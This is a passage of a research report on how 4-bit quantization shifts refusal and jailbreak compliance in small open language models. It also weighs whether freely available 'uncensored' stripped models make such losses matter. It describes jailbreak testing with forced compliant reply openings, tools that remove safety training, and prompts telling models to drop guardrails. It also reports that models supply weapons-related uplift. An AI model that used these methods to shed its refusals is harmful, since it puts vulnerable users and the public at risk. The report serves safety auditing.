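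The size of Qwen2.5-3B's loss is uncertain. The judge's estimate has a 95% interval of 2.8 to 9.8 points, while the estimate from human labels is 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Kaya, the only human labeller, checked all 101 prompts on which the judge had scored the two builds differently. On those, the 4-bit build alone gave a harmful reply 34 times and the original alone nine times. That difference of 25 prompts accounts for only 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The rest comes from a sample of 50 prompts on which the judge had scored both builds alike. Each prompt sampled from the larger of these groups stands for about 16 others, so a difference of roughly five prompts produces most of the remaining 15 points. The evidence for the direction of the shift is good, but the human estimate of its size is very imprecise. The judge's estimate may be too low, since the judge undercounted harm in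 this test.

Llama 3.2 3B's 4-bit build complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original, but it was no better at recognising harm. It also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, compared with 9.5% for the original, while its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. Kaya did not preregister the test with jailbreak-style harmless requests, so that result is more tentative.

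Qwen3-4B's 4-bit build may have become slightly more compliant overall, although any shift was too small to be significant in the main test. In a trial with 200 jailbreak prompts, the build complied 10.0 points more often than the original model, but the gap shrank to 3.8 points on the 400 new prompts. On a separate collection of harmful requests, it also complied 3.8 points more often, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.0. Its refusal rate on the harmless jailbreak-style requests was 8.6 points lower.

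Each shift also depends on how the reply begins. When Kaya reran the jailbreak prompts and started each reply with a generic compliant opening, Llama 3.2 3B's drop shrank to a non-significant 1.3 points. Qwen2.5-3B's compliance didn't change significantly on those prompts either. Its shift may require a more strongly compliant opening, different requests, or both. An audit that used only one of these settings would have found a problem in one model and missed the change in the other.

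### Changed answers and unchanged rates

Before testing 4-bit builds, Kaya measured how often replies change when the model has barely changed. Kaya ran the same full-precision weights twice, always choosing the most probable token, and got identical text. The 8-bit builds predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but only 7% to 35% of their forced-start replies matched the originals word for word. The judge's label changed for 9.6% of prompts with Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% with Llama 3.2 3B and 3.0% with Qwen3-4B, but the overall rates moved by no more than 1.2 points, within the margin of error.

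According to Kaya, many replies are close to the boundary between complying and refusing, especially after a forced start. A tiny change in the weights can alter an early token, and the rest of the reply follows from it. Some replies change from refusal to compliance, and about as many change the other way.

The 4-bit builds show why the direction of the changes matters. In the forced start, 104 of Llama 3.2 3B's 562 labels changed, 52 in each direction, so its compliance rate stayed the same. Qwen2.5-3B had 101 changes, but 68 were toward harmful content and 33 away from it. Counting only the refusals that each build lost would have made Llama look damaged too. The lost refusals that Li and colleagues counted in models for small devices could mislead in the same way.

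Random sampling can change a model's answers even without quantization. In Kaya's tests with sampling on, two runs of the same full-precision model disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four models at four temperatures, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, with five random seeds each. Between 18% and 28% of prompts received both refusals and compliant answers.

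Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, varied precision and temperature together in nine models and collected about 322,000 replies. Higher temperatures made decisions much less stable in the more vulnerable models. The flip rate reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.0, though average compliance often changed only modestly. The combined effect of quantization and temperature was mostly no larger than the sum of their separate effects.

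### Copies with the same amount of error

To find out whether the size of the rounding error explained the two shifts, Kaya built copies of each model with other errors of the same size. The method starts by subtracting each original weight from its rounded version. If W is a matrix of original weights and E the matrix of rounding errors, the 4-bit build computes with W + E. Kaya then made several alternatives:

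- The mirrored copy uses W − E, so every weight moves by the same distance in the opposite direction.
- Three shuffled copies keep the same errors but rearrange them within each block of 64 weights.
- Three random copies replace the errors with random noise, scaled to have the same overall size in each row of the matrix.
- The half and double doses use W + ½E and W + 2E.

The four weights from the earlier rounding example show what these changes do:

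| Original | Rounded | Mirrored | Shuffled (one example) | Half dose | Double dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.160 | −0.160 | −0.160 | −0.169 | −0.160 | −0.160 |
| 0.137 | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.137 | 0.1385 | 0.143 |
| −0.052 | −0.060 | −0.044 | −0.049 | −0.056 | −0.068 |
| 0.009 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.0045 | −0.009 |

Kaya stored all these copies at 16 bits. As a check, one copy held the rounded weights themselves at 16 bits. It reproduced both shifts, so they come from the changed weights and not from the software that runs 4-bit files. These are the changes in compliance, in points:

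| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Rounded weights at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Mirrored errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half dose | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double dose | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The mirrored copies moved in the opposite direction from the real builds, and the six shuffled and random copies moved by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama 3.2 3B. If the size of the error determined the shift, all of these copies would have moved about as far as the real build, in the same direction.

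The mirrored copy also allows a rough split of each shift into two parts. One part reverses when the errors reverse, and the other stays the same either way:

reversing part = (shift with E − shift with −E) ÷ 2

constant part = (shift with E + shift with −E) ÷ 2

For Qwen2.5-3B, the part of the shift that reverses in the mirrored copy is (6.2 + 3.0) ÷ 2 = 4.6 points, and the part that stays constant is 1.6 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the two parts are −7.0 and −3.3 points. Neither mirrored copy on its own differs significantly from the original model, but the reversing part is clearly different from zero for both models. Up to a third of Llama 3.2 3B's shift could still be a general response to disturbance.

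The results at different doses support the same conclusion. More of the same error produced a larger shift in the same direction, and the relation was nearly linear. Checking only how well a build predicts text can miss this shift. The half-dose Llama copy's perplexity rose by only about 0.5%, yet its jailbreak compliance rate fell by 5.8 points.

These controls show that the particular error matters, but they don't show that rounding errors are worse than other errors. One random copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied 6.5 points more often than the original, and one shuffled copy complied 7.3 points less often. The real build's compliance rate changed more than that of any of the six copies, but the copies' results varied so much that six are too few to tell how unusual the real build is. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only where the real build had already shown a shift, which makes the real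 build more likely to look extreme. The error in a 4-bit build could be one draw from a wide range of disturbances, some of which weaken refusals while others strengthen them.

### Different builds at the same bit width

If the exact error matters, different conversion methods should give different results on the same model, and Kaya also found that they do. The table again shows changes in compliance, each measured against a full-precision copy run in the same software.

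| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlx-lm default | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | conversion failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Q4_K_M did not significantly change how often either model complied. Its extra half bit per weight doesn't explain this, because an mlx-lm build of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5.00 bits per weight complied 4.1 points more often.

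The MXFP4 build of Llama 3.2 3B is harder to explain. It moved the model in the same direction as the default build, and further, even though the two builds' errors are almost unrelated (their typical cosine similarity is 0.07, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 an unrelated one). The shuffled copies also shifted by an average of −4.8 points, about half the real shift. Shuffling within a block preserves the block's average error, which random noise does not, so that average may matter. Llama 3.2 3B may also have some tendency to refuse more under certain kinds of disturbance, in addition to responding to the specific errors.

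Other work also shows that bit width is a poor guide to a build's behaviour. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes tests on a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between listed answers. Rounding its main weights to four bits changed 75.6% of its decisions with one scale per matrix, but only 5.5% with one scale for every 32 inputs. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, compared 66 quantized variants of four models and found no method that was consistently safest.

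Results also varied by model in Prasad and Pal's audit. Seven of the nine models complied with the same share of harmful requests or a smaller one after 4-bit AWQ conversion, while SmolLM3-3B's compliance rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Testing only SmolLM3-3B would have led to a very different conclusion from testing the other models.

Kaya's findings can explain why audits disagree about the direction of a change, and why one 4-bit build loses several points while another loses none. They explain Kadadekar's losses of more than 60 points less well, because no 4-bit build in Kaya's study lost nearly that much by the judge's count. Keyword counting, poor conversion and the choice of calibration text are more likely to have contributed to losses that large. Conversions sometimes fail badly. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B had more than 10,000 times the perplexity of the original, and Kaya excluded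 it from the analysis.

### Lost capability and damaged neurons

Quantization can weaken refusals by making a model worse at everything, as it did with Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B. But capability loss is a poor guide to which builds will shift. In all three of Kaya's models, MXFP4 raised perplexity more than any other working 4-bit format. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity by about 30%, yet left that model's forced-start compliance almost unchanged. The default build of Llama 3.2 3B raised perplexity by only about 4%, but its compliance shifted by 10 points. Kaya measured perplexity on the original model's own harmless replies and ran no benchmark of practical tasks, so some other measure of capability might predict the shifts better.

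*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports a similar mismatch for KV cache compression. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. No tested bit width was safe for all eleven models, which ranged from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Another possibility is that rounding does the most damage to the parts of a model that handle dangerous requests. Kadadekar selected the 5% of neurons in each examined layer whose responses to harmful and harmless prompts differed most. Across the AWQ and GPTQ builds, these neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others. But the extra error appeared throughout the set, and its size didn't predict which builds had hidden refusal losses. Damage to these neurons might still be part of how rounding changes refusals, but it gives no obvious reason why a build would refuse more.

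### Movement along the refusal direction

A language model represents a prompt internally as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in this space largely controls refusal in many chat models. Moving the point one way along this direction makes the model refuse, and removing the direction makes it comply. Quantization might rotate the direction so that the model no longer uses it properly, or leave it intact but move prompts along it.

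A change in the refusal direction seems unlikely to explain why some quantized builds refuse less. In every quantized build that Kadadekar checked, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's, including in builds that had stopped refusing many requests.

Kaya tested the second by measuring how far each prompt had moved along the direction just before the reply continued. In the real builds, prompts moved as expected, by 0.80 toward compliance for Qwen2.5-3B in the forced start and by 0.13 toward refusal for Llama 3.2 3B in the free start. In the mirrored copies, they moved the other way. But Qwen2.5-3B's MXFP4 build also moved prompts 0.61 toward compliance without complying more. The default build of Qwen2.5-3B moved prompts even further, by 1.42, in the free start, where it did not comply more often. The double-dose copy of Llama 3.2 3B had the largest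 drop in compliance in the study, yet its prompts moved toward compliance.

Across all the copies, the link between movement and behaviour was weak for Llama 3.2 3B and not statistically significant for Qwen2.5-3B. One reason may be that recognising danger and deciding to refuse are separate processes. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) propose measuring recognition separately by checking which words about risk or illegality a model is close to producing before it replies. This could distinguish a build that no longer recognises a dangerous request from one that recognises it and answers anyway.

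### Thin margins

The account with the most evidence behind it concerns how close each decision was to going the other way. Call the distance from the boundary the margin, m, and suppose a request gets a refusal when m is positive. If rounding adds random noise with a typical size of σ, the chance that a refusal flips to compliance is

P(flip) = Φ(−m ÷ σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A refusal with a margin of half σ flips 31% of the time. At 2σ the chance is 2.3%, and at 3σ about 0.1%. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* uses a model of this kind for refusals.

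*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests the same formula on reward models, which score replies during training. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 88.9% to 100% of flipped decisions had margins below 2σ. In a study of 50 quantized models, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found that uncertain answers to questions about social bias were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. They also used preference training to alter the models' uncertainty and found evidence that uncertainty causes the flips.

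Thin margins would explain why refusal rates on blunt harmful requests often change little. When Kaya did not supply the opening of the answer, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 1.6% of the 562 harmful requests at full precision and 4.3% at four bits, a smaller rise than when the opening was supplied. Ferrara's 27B model, whose refusal rate barely moved as precision fell, may have had wide margins on most direct requests. The explanation also fits SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest refusals of Prasad and Pal's nine models before quantization and whose refusals weakened the most after it.

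However, a model's original failure rate only imperfectly predicts how much quantization will worsen it. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports that quantized models using software tools mostly repeated mistakes the originals already made occasionally, and only 0.18% of failures were new. But of two Qwen models that almost never failed at full precision, the one that failed less often got worse by more. Its failure rate rose by 0.95 percentage points from 0.26%, while the other's rose from 0.38% to 0.47%. A model can have a low failure rate even if many of its decisions were only just correct.

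The noise formula can also fail outright. In *The Vulnerability Window*, it predicted that a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, acting as a judge of other models' replies, would flip 23.6% of its decisions. The model actually flipped 37.6%, many of them with margins of 3σ to 5σ, where the formula predicts almost no flips. Kaya describes a similar finding by Razan and Shivam (2026), who compared random noise with real 4-bit errors. The weakest refusals broke, but more broke than the noise predicted.

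Thin margins also do little to explain whether a build will refuse more or less. Random noise pushes borderline refusals toward compliance and borderline compliance toward refusal, so any net change depends on how many prompts lie on each side of the boundary. The mirrored errors are as large as the real ones, so they should produce the same net change, but in Kaya's tests they produced the opposite one. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) offer a different version of the thin-margin explanation in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to Kaya, they found in sixteen models that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise, and shrinks them more for some kinds of decision than for others. But if the shrinking were a general effect of damage, it should also appear in the mirrored copies.

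Kaya's results fit better if rounding also pushes many margins the same way:

new margin = m + b + noise

Here b is a shift that depends on the model, the build and the kind of prompt. It reverses when the errors reverse and grows as they grow. Whether a build refuses more or less overall depends on b, while the margins determine which replies are easy to change. Kaya found no way to predict b for a new build from its bit width, perplexity or movement along the refusal direction.

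## Do weaker refusals matter if safeguards can be removed outright?

A quantized build that refuses less than its original may add little to the risk of misuse, because people can already get models that rarely refuse. Anyone who has a model's weights can deliberately remove its refusals, and thousands of the resulting *stripped models*, often advertised as "uncensored", are free to download. By comparison, an accidental drop of a few points in the refusal rate looks minor. But many people who meet a refusal may never look for a stripped model, and for them it still matters how reliably the ordinary build refuses.

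### The availability argument

The argument is about marginal risk, the extra risk a change adds to what is already available. For example, someone might want help writing malware and have a laptop that can run an 8-billion-parameter model. A model of that size with its safeguards removed will probably answer more of their requests than a quantized build whose refusal rate has fallen by 10 points. If both are free, the quantized build gives this person no new ability.

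Kaya also notes in passing that forcing the start of a reply is not a realistic attack on a model running on someone's own computer, because that person could remove the safety training directly.

The argument applies less well to people who don't hold the weights. Someone who uses a shop's chat assistant or rents a model from an inference provider can't alter the model. They could download a model with its safeguards removed instead, but they would have to know that such models exist, choose one and have a computer that can run it.

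If the availability of copies with their safeguards removed makes a 10-point loss of refusals unimportant, it should make the loss of all refusals nearly as unimportant, and training open models to refuse would prevent little misuse. Some people accept that conclusion. But anyone who thinks the original refusals stop some misuse should expect a build that has lost a tenth of them to stop somewhat less.

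### The supply of stripped models

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models whose safeguards had been stripped with one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). By its maker's count, people had used one removal tool to create more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and those models had been downloaded 13 million times, the Financial Times reported the same month in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The number of people who downloaded them must be smaller, since one person may download several models or the same one repeatedly.

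In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models stripped of their safeguards and published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, about 2.4 copies for each original. People published about 89 originals a month until automated removal became popular in November 2025, and about 338 a month after that. These counts are approximate because a language model sorted the search results and nobody measured its accuracy.

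Models stripped of their safeguards come in the same compressed formats as ordinary ones, including GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. Someone who can run an ordinary 4-bit build on cheap hardware can usually run a stripped one of the same size, so hardware requirements don't undermine the availability argument.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, but this much larger count isn't comparable with the earlier ones because it includes any model without proper safeguards. Its most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer never trained to refuse.

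None of these figures measures how many people use stripped models to cause harm. NPR mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks among the legitimate uses, and several accounts on X described using such models to make pornography. The counts do show that anyone who wants a stripped model can easily find one.

### A stripped copy and quantized builds on the same questions

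Most audits of quantized models don't include a copy with its safeguards deliberately removed, which makes it hard to judge how large the accidental loss from quantization is. Kharinaev and colleagues did include one in the first version of their paper and gave it the same questions as several quantized builds of Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers started with XSafety, a collection with 2,800 English prompts, and looked for those that most called for a refusal. For each prompt, GPT-4o estimated ten times, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to deflect or decline. The researchers dropped prompts averaging below 50 and removed unclear ones by hand, leaving 1,067. They then presented replies from four versions of the tested model in random order to five people with linguistics degrees, who rated them.

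| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Safe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 90.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 4-bit build (QUIK) | 90.8% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 2-bit build (QuIP#) | 78.8% | 13.5% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| Stripped copy, 16 bits | 58.7% | 37.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

Across the 1,067 questions, the 4-bit build gave about 4 more unsafe replies than the original, the 2-bit build about 65 more and the stripped copy about 317 more. The 4-bit build's increase is too small to mean much, especially since the raters often disagreed (their agreement score was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The 2-bit build's increase was about a fifth of the stripped copy's, and the 2-bit build also produced much more gibberish and repetition.

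This is good evidence for the availability argument, but the human raters saw only one 4-bit build, an unusually good one. The researchers also used a judge model, Gemma 2 27B, to score more builds, and its ratings matched the human labels 92% of the time. The table shows the change in the share of safe replies, in percentage points, on the 1,067 selected questions and on all 2,800 prompts.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Selected questions | All prompts |
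|---|---|---|
| 4-bit QUIK | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4-bit AWQ | −3.6 | −0.6 |
| 4-bit QuIP# | −8.6 | −4.5 |
| 2-bit AQLM | −4.0 | −2.3 |
| 2-bit QuIP# | −8.8 | −8.7 |
| Stripped copy, 16 bits | −29.8 | −10.4 |

On the selected questions, the worst 4-bit build lost 29% as many safe replies as the stripped copy did. QUIK wasn't reliably the best method, since on Mistral 7B it lost 8.4 points, the most of the three 4-bit methods.

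The comparison also depends on the choice of questions. The 2-bit QuIP# build lost 30% as many safe replies as the stripped copy on the selected questions, but 83% as many on the whole collection. Stripping mainly removes refusals, so its effect should be largest on questions that call for a refusal. Heavy compression can spoil any kind of reply, and some of the replies that stopped counting as safe will have been nonsense.

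This study also counted insults, stereotypes and reckless advice about investments or marriage as "unsafe", along with help with crimes, so the stripped copy's 37% is not the share of criminal requests that it would fulfil. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

Stripping also reduced accuracy. Kharinaev and colleagues gave each version factual questions with one useful passage and two misleading ones. The original included the correct answer 68.4% of the time, the quantized builds 61.7% to 67.2%, and the stripped copy 58.7%. If stripped models were generally this much worse, a malicious user would have some reason to prefer an ordinary build with weak refusals. But the test covered only one stripped copy, and other methods of removing refusals may do less damage.

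### People who use the default

The availability argument is about what people could download, but the amount of misuse depends on what they use. Many people never choose between builds. They pick a well-known model in a program, and the program downloads whichever file its developers set as the default.

*Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) and the internet-scanning company Censys, gives some idea of how uniform the results are. It examined 175,108 computers that ran Ollama, a free program for using models locally, and were left open to the internet. Q4_K_M files were on 48% of them, and 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantized and 16-bit models recorded. At least 201 of the machines, about one in 870, used standing instructions that told the model to drop its guardrails. The scan could read only instructions that the machines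 exposed, so there may be more, and the count doesn't measure how many models had been modified to remove their safeguards. These machines may also differ from ordinary home users' laptops.

Stripped models are also a small share of the models on Hugging Face. NPR counted roughly 6,000 of them in May 2026. Even if all of these were in GGUF format, they would make up less than 4% of the GGUF models that Levine and colleagues found there that month.

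The popularity of Q4_K_M is also reassuring because builds in that format kept their refusals well in both Kadadekar's and Kaya's tests. If most home users run such builds, the typical accidental loss of refusals may be small regardless of how many stripped models exist. Kadadekar found larger losses in AWQ and GPTQ builds, which companies serving many users at once may also run.

Ease of use seems to affect even people who want a stripped model. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended a stripped model, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Developers were creating about 30 applications of either kind a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as simple installation services matured and several months before the surge in newly stripped models. The timing doesn't prove the cause,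 but it suggests that many developers were waiting for an easier way to install a model, even though suitable models already existed.

### Counting the extra requests

A short calculation makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose people send N harmful requests to a quantized build. Let d be the fall in its refusal rate compared with the original, and let s be the share of refused users who would switch to a stripped model and get their answer there. Then:

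extra requests served = N × d × (1 − s)

For example, suppose the original model would refuse 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and the build refuses 800. The build now answers 100 requests that the original would have refused, so d is 0.10. If a tenth of those 100 requests would otherwise have gone to a stripped model, the build accounts for the other 90, but if nine-tenths would have, it accounts for only 10.

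The next table gives the result for 1,000 requests. All of the values of d and s are illustrative.

| Fall in refusal rate (d) | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 450 | 250 | 50 |

People who make the availability argument are in effect claiming that s is close to 1, while their critics claim it is much lower. A build can still do harm when s is high. If s is 0.9, a build that has lost half its refusals adds 50 answered requests. That is ten times as many as a build that has lost one percentage point adds when s is 0.5.

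The value of d can be negative, as it was for Kaya's default 4-bit build of Llama 3.2 3B on jailbreak prompts. By the same formula, such a build would prevent some harmful answers, except among users who switched.

A single value of s hides large differences between people. Imagine that 300 of the 1,000 requests come from determined users, 95% of whom would switch after a refusal, and 700 from casual users, 5% of whom would. With d at 0.10 for both groups:

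- determined users: 300 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1.5 extra requests served
- casual users: 700 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 66.5 extra requests served

These numbers are also invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. If one group is far more likely to switch, most of the extra answers go to the other group. The exceptions are when determined users send nearly all the requests, or when the build's lost refusals are concentrated in the kinds of request those users make.

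There is also reason to expect s to be lower among users of ordinary builds than among malicious users in general. People who set out to find an unrestricted model may install a stripped one from the start. Those who do never encounter the ordinary build's refusals, so their requests aren't part of N. The remaining users are disproportionately people who didn't know about stripped models, didn't want one or hadn't planned to ask for anything harmful.

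The formula leaves out other ways a refused user might get an answer, such as rephrasing the request, trying a jailbreak, asking a different mainstream model or using a search engine. Each of these would reduce the number of answers for which the build is responsible. The formula also weights all requests equally, although some are more serious than others.

### What is known about switching

Nobody appears to have measured s. Measuring it would require following the same people from a refusal to whatever they used next, but the available evidence comes from logs that end when a user leaves.

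Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how refusals affect whether users continue a conversation. Because of random sampling, a model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the prompt's content and risk score. The data came from two public collections of real conversations with 15 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024.

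Kireyev had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 combinations of model and collection. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of those six, the estimate was an increase of 8.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Kireyev traced it to users who kept retrying the refused request.

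So refusals put some people off, and others push back. But the results don't give a value for s, or even an upper limit. A user who gets an answer and leaves satisfied looks the same in this measure as one who is refused and switches to a stripped model, because neither sends another message.

Some users who leave a conversation start another. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied 275,635 story prompts from WildChat, one of the two collections Kireyev used. They linked each reworked prompt to the earlier version it most resembled, which gave 24,291 groups of related prompts. For 94.2% of the linked prompts, the earlier version came from a different conversation.

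That figure covers all edits to stories, not only those that followed a refusal, but it suggests that some of the people who stopped replying in Kireyev's data may have tried again in a new chat. Wanting to change a story is also very different from wanting to commit a crime. And the logs can't show who moved to a stripped model.

For committed criminals, s could be close to 1. NPR describes a cybercrime forum where someone asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another member recommended a removal tool. Someone in that kind of community can learn from a single reply that stripped models exist. As more people hear about these models and installing them gets easier, s will probably rise for other users too.

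### Who the extra users are

Weaker refusals make a difference with users whom a working refusal would have stopped. These are likely to be teenagers, people acting out of anger or curiosity, and customers of an app whose deployer chose the model, rather than organised criminals or experienced hackers. Some will be a danger mainly to themselves. A person in crisis who asks a chatbot about suicide hasn't gone looking for a model without safeguards, and a bad answer is hardly less harmful because such a model exists elsewhere.

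Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR he worried most that models stripped of their safeguards could egg users on, particularly someone with no other social contact. A quantized model that has lost some of its refusals might do the same to someone who never looked for a model without safeguards.

How much harm these users could do depends on what they ask for. Building a weapon or running a long fraud takes persistence, and someone who gives up after one refusal probably wouldn't have finished. The availability argument is therefore most convincing for crimes that take planning and skill. It is much weaker for a threatening message, a humiliating story about a classmate or instructions for self-harm, where a single answer may be enough to do harm.

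## What does a compliant open model add to a malicious user's abilities?

A model that refuses less helps a malicious user only if its answers let them do something they couldn't do before. Small models often lack the knowledge for difficult technical work, while the strongest open models can carry out much of a simulated cyberattack on their own. Researchers have mostly measured the loss of refusals in small models.

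### Uplift and marginal risk

*Uplift* is what a model adds to a person's ability to do harm. If 5% of people who attempt some dangerous task would succeed with a search engine alone, and 7% would succeed with a search engine and a model, the model's uplift is 2 percentage points, or a 1.4-fold increase. A model that only repeats information found in an encyclopedia provides almost no uplift, even if the subject is alarming.

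The baseline for marginal risk also includes every model already available. A new model can therefore help someone much more than a search engine would and still add little marginal risk, if an equally capable model with its refusals removed is already free.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of this idea. It asks analysts to name a specific threat, assess how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it, and then look for evidence that open models make it worse. The paper concluded that research at the time was too thin to show how much open models added to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Several groups have since tried to measure this added risk.

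### Is the information only a web search away?

A common objection to concerns about compliant models is that anyone can find the same information online. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of technology, tested this in a pilot study reported in July 2026. It put prompts to 27 models, 23 with open weights and four closed, and graded nearly 2,500 replies. For comparison, it ran equivalent automated web searches to gather what a competent person could find in about the same time.

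About a third of the replies gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what the searches returned. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went further than the public material. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they warned about the danger but still supplied the content.

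The test was easy for the models, because each prompt asked one question, with no jailbreak and no second attempt. Tech Against Terrorism also varied the user's stated reason for asking. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was the same. That 25-point difference is larger than the loss of refusals in most of the quantized builds that researchers have audited. Some of the difference is desirable, because real researchers ask such questions.

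Refusals also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations.

Two of the 27 models were stripped builds, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests and so raise the overall average. If every model answered about the same number of prompts, the other 25 could have given real help in as few as 27% or 28% of their replies. The pilot also pooled results from 7-billion-parameter models and the largest flagships, so its headline figures don't show how uplift changes with model size.

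The pilot is good evidence against the claim that models offer nothing beyond a search engine. It is weaker evidence about whether models help people carry out attacks, because the graders only assessed text that no one tried to use, and a reader may be unable to act on a reply even if it contains more than a search would return.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026) that generative AI can make terrorists more efficient but is unlikely to change terrorism much. They also argue that many of the predicted threats are hypothetical and rest on worst-case reasoning. Terrorists have historically preferred tools that are accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt. If they already have methods with these qualities, better technical advice may not affect what they do.

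Tech Against Terrorism, which also keeps a record of real plots involving AI, accepts most of this argument. But it points out that a stripped model on a private computer fits the same list of preferences very well. It also thinks the web-search objection is about the wrong kind of help. Over a long exchange, a model could settle someone's doubts, correct their mistakes and make them feel that somebody takes the project seriously, even if it never reveals a decisive secret. The pilot couldn't test this because it allowed only one reply per prompt.

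The two sides disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. A modest gain in efficiency may change little for an established group with experienced members, money and methods it trusts, but it may matter more to a teenager radicalising alone, who has none of these. Saving time is also a form of uplift, since someone who would have given up after a month of confusing research might persist through a week of it.

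### Novices with and without models

Controlled trials test uplift more directly by giving people the same tasks with and without a model. Two February 2026 studies did this for biology, and their results look very different.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor or protocol, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks.

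| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people with models and five without them completed the central tasks, so the first row is very weak evidence about the size of any effect. The only statistically significant difference in success rates was the one for regular attenders. After the planned analysis, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI models slightly reducing success, having no effect, or doubling it.

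People with models did tend to get further before they stopped. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models than without reached the step, and those with models grew cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The researchers used models without the companies' safety classifiers, so those filters don't explain the weak result.

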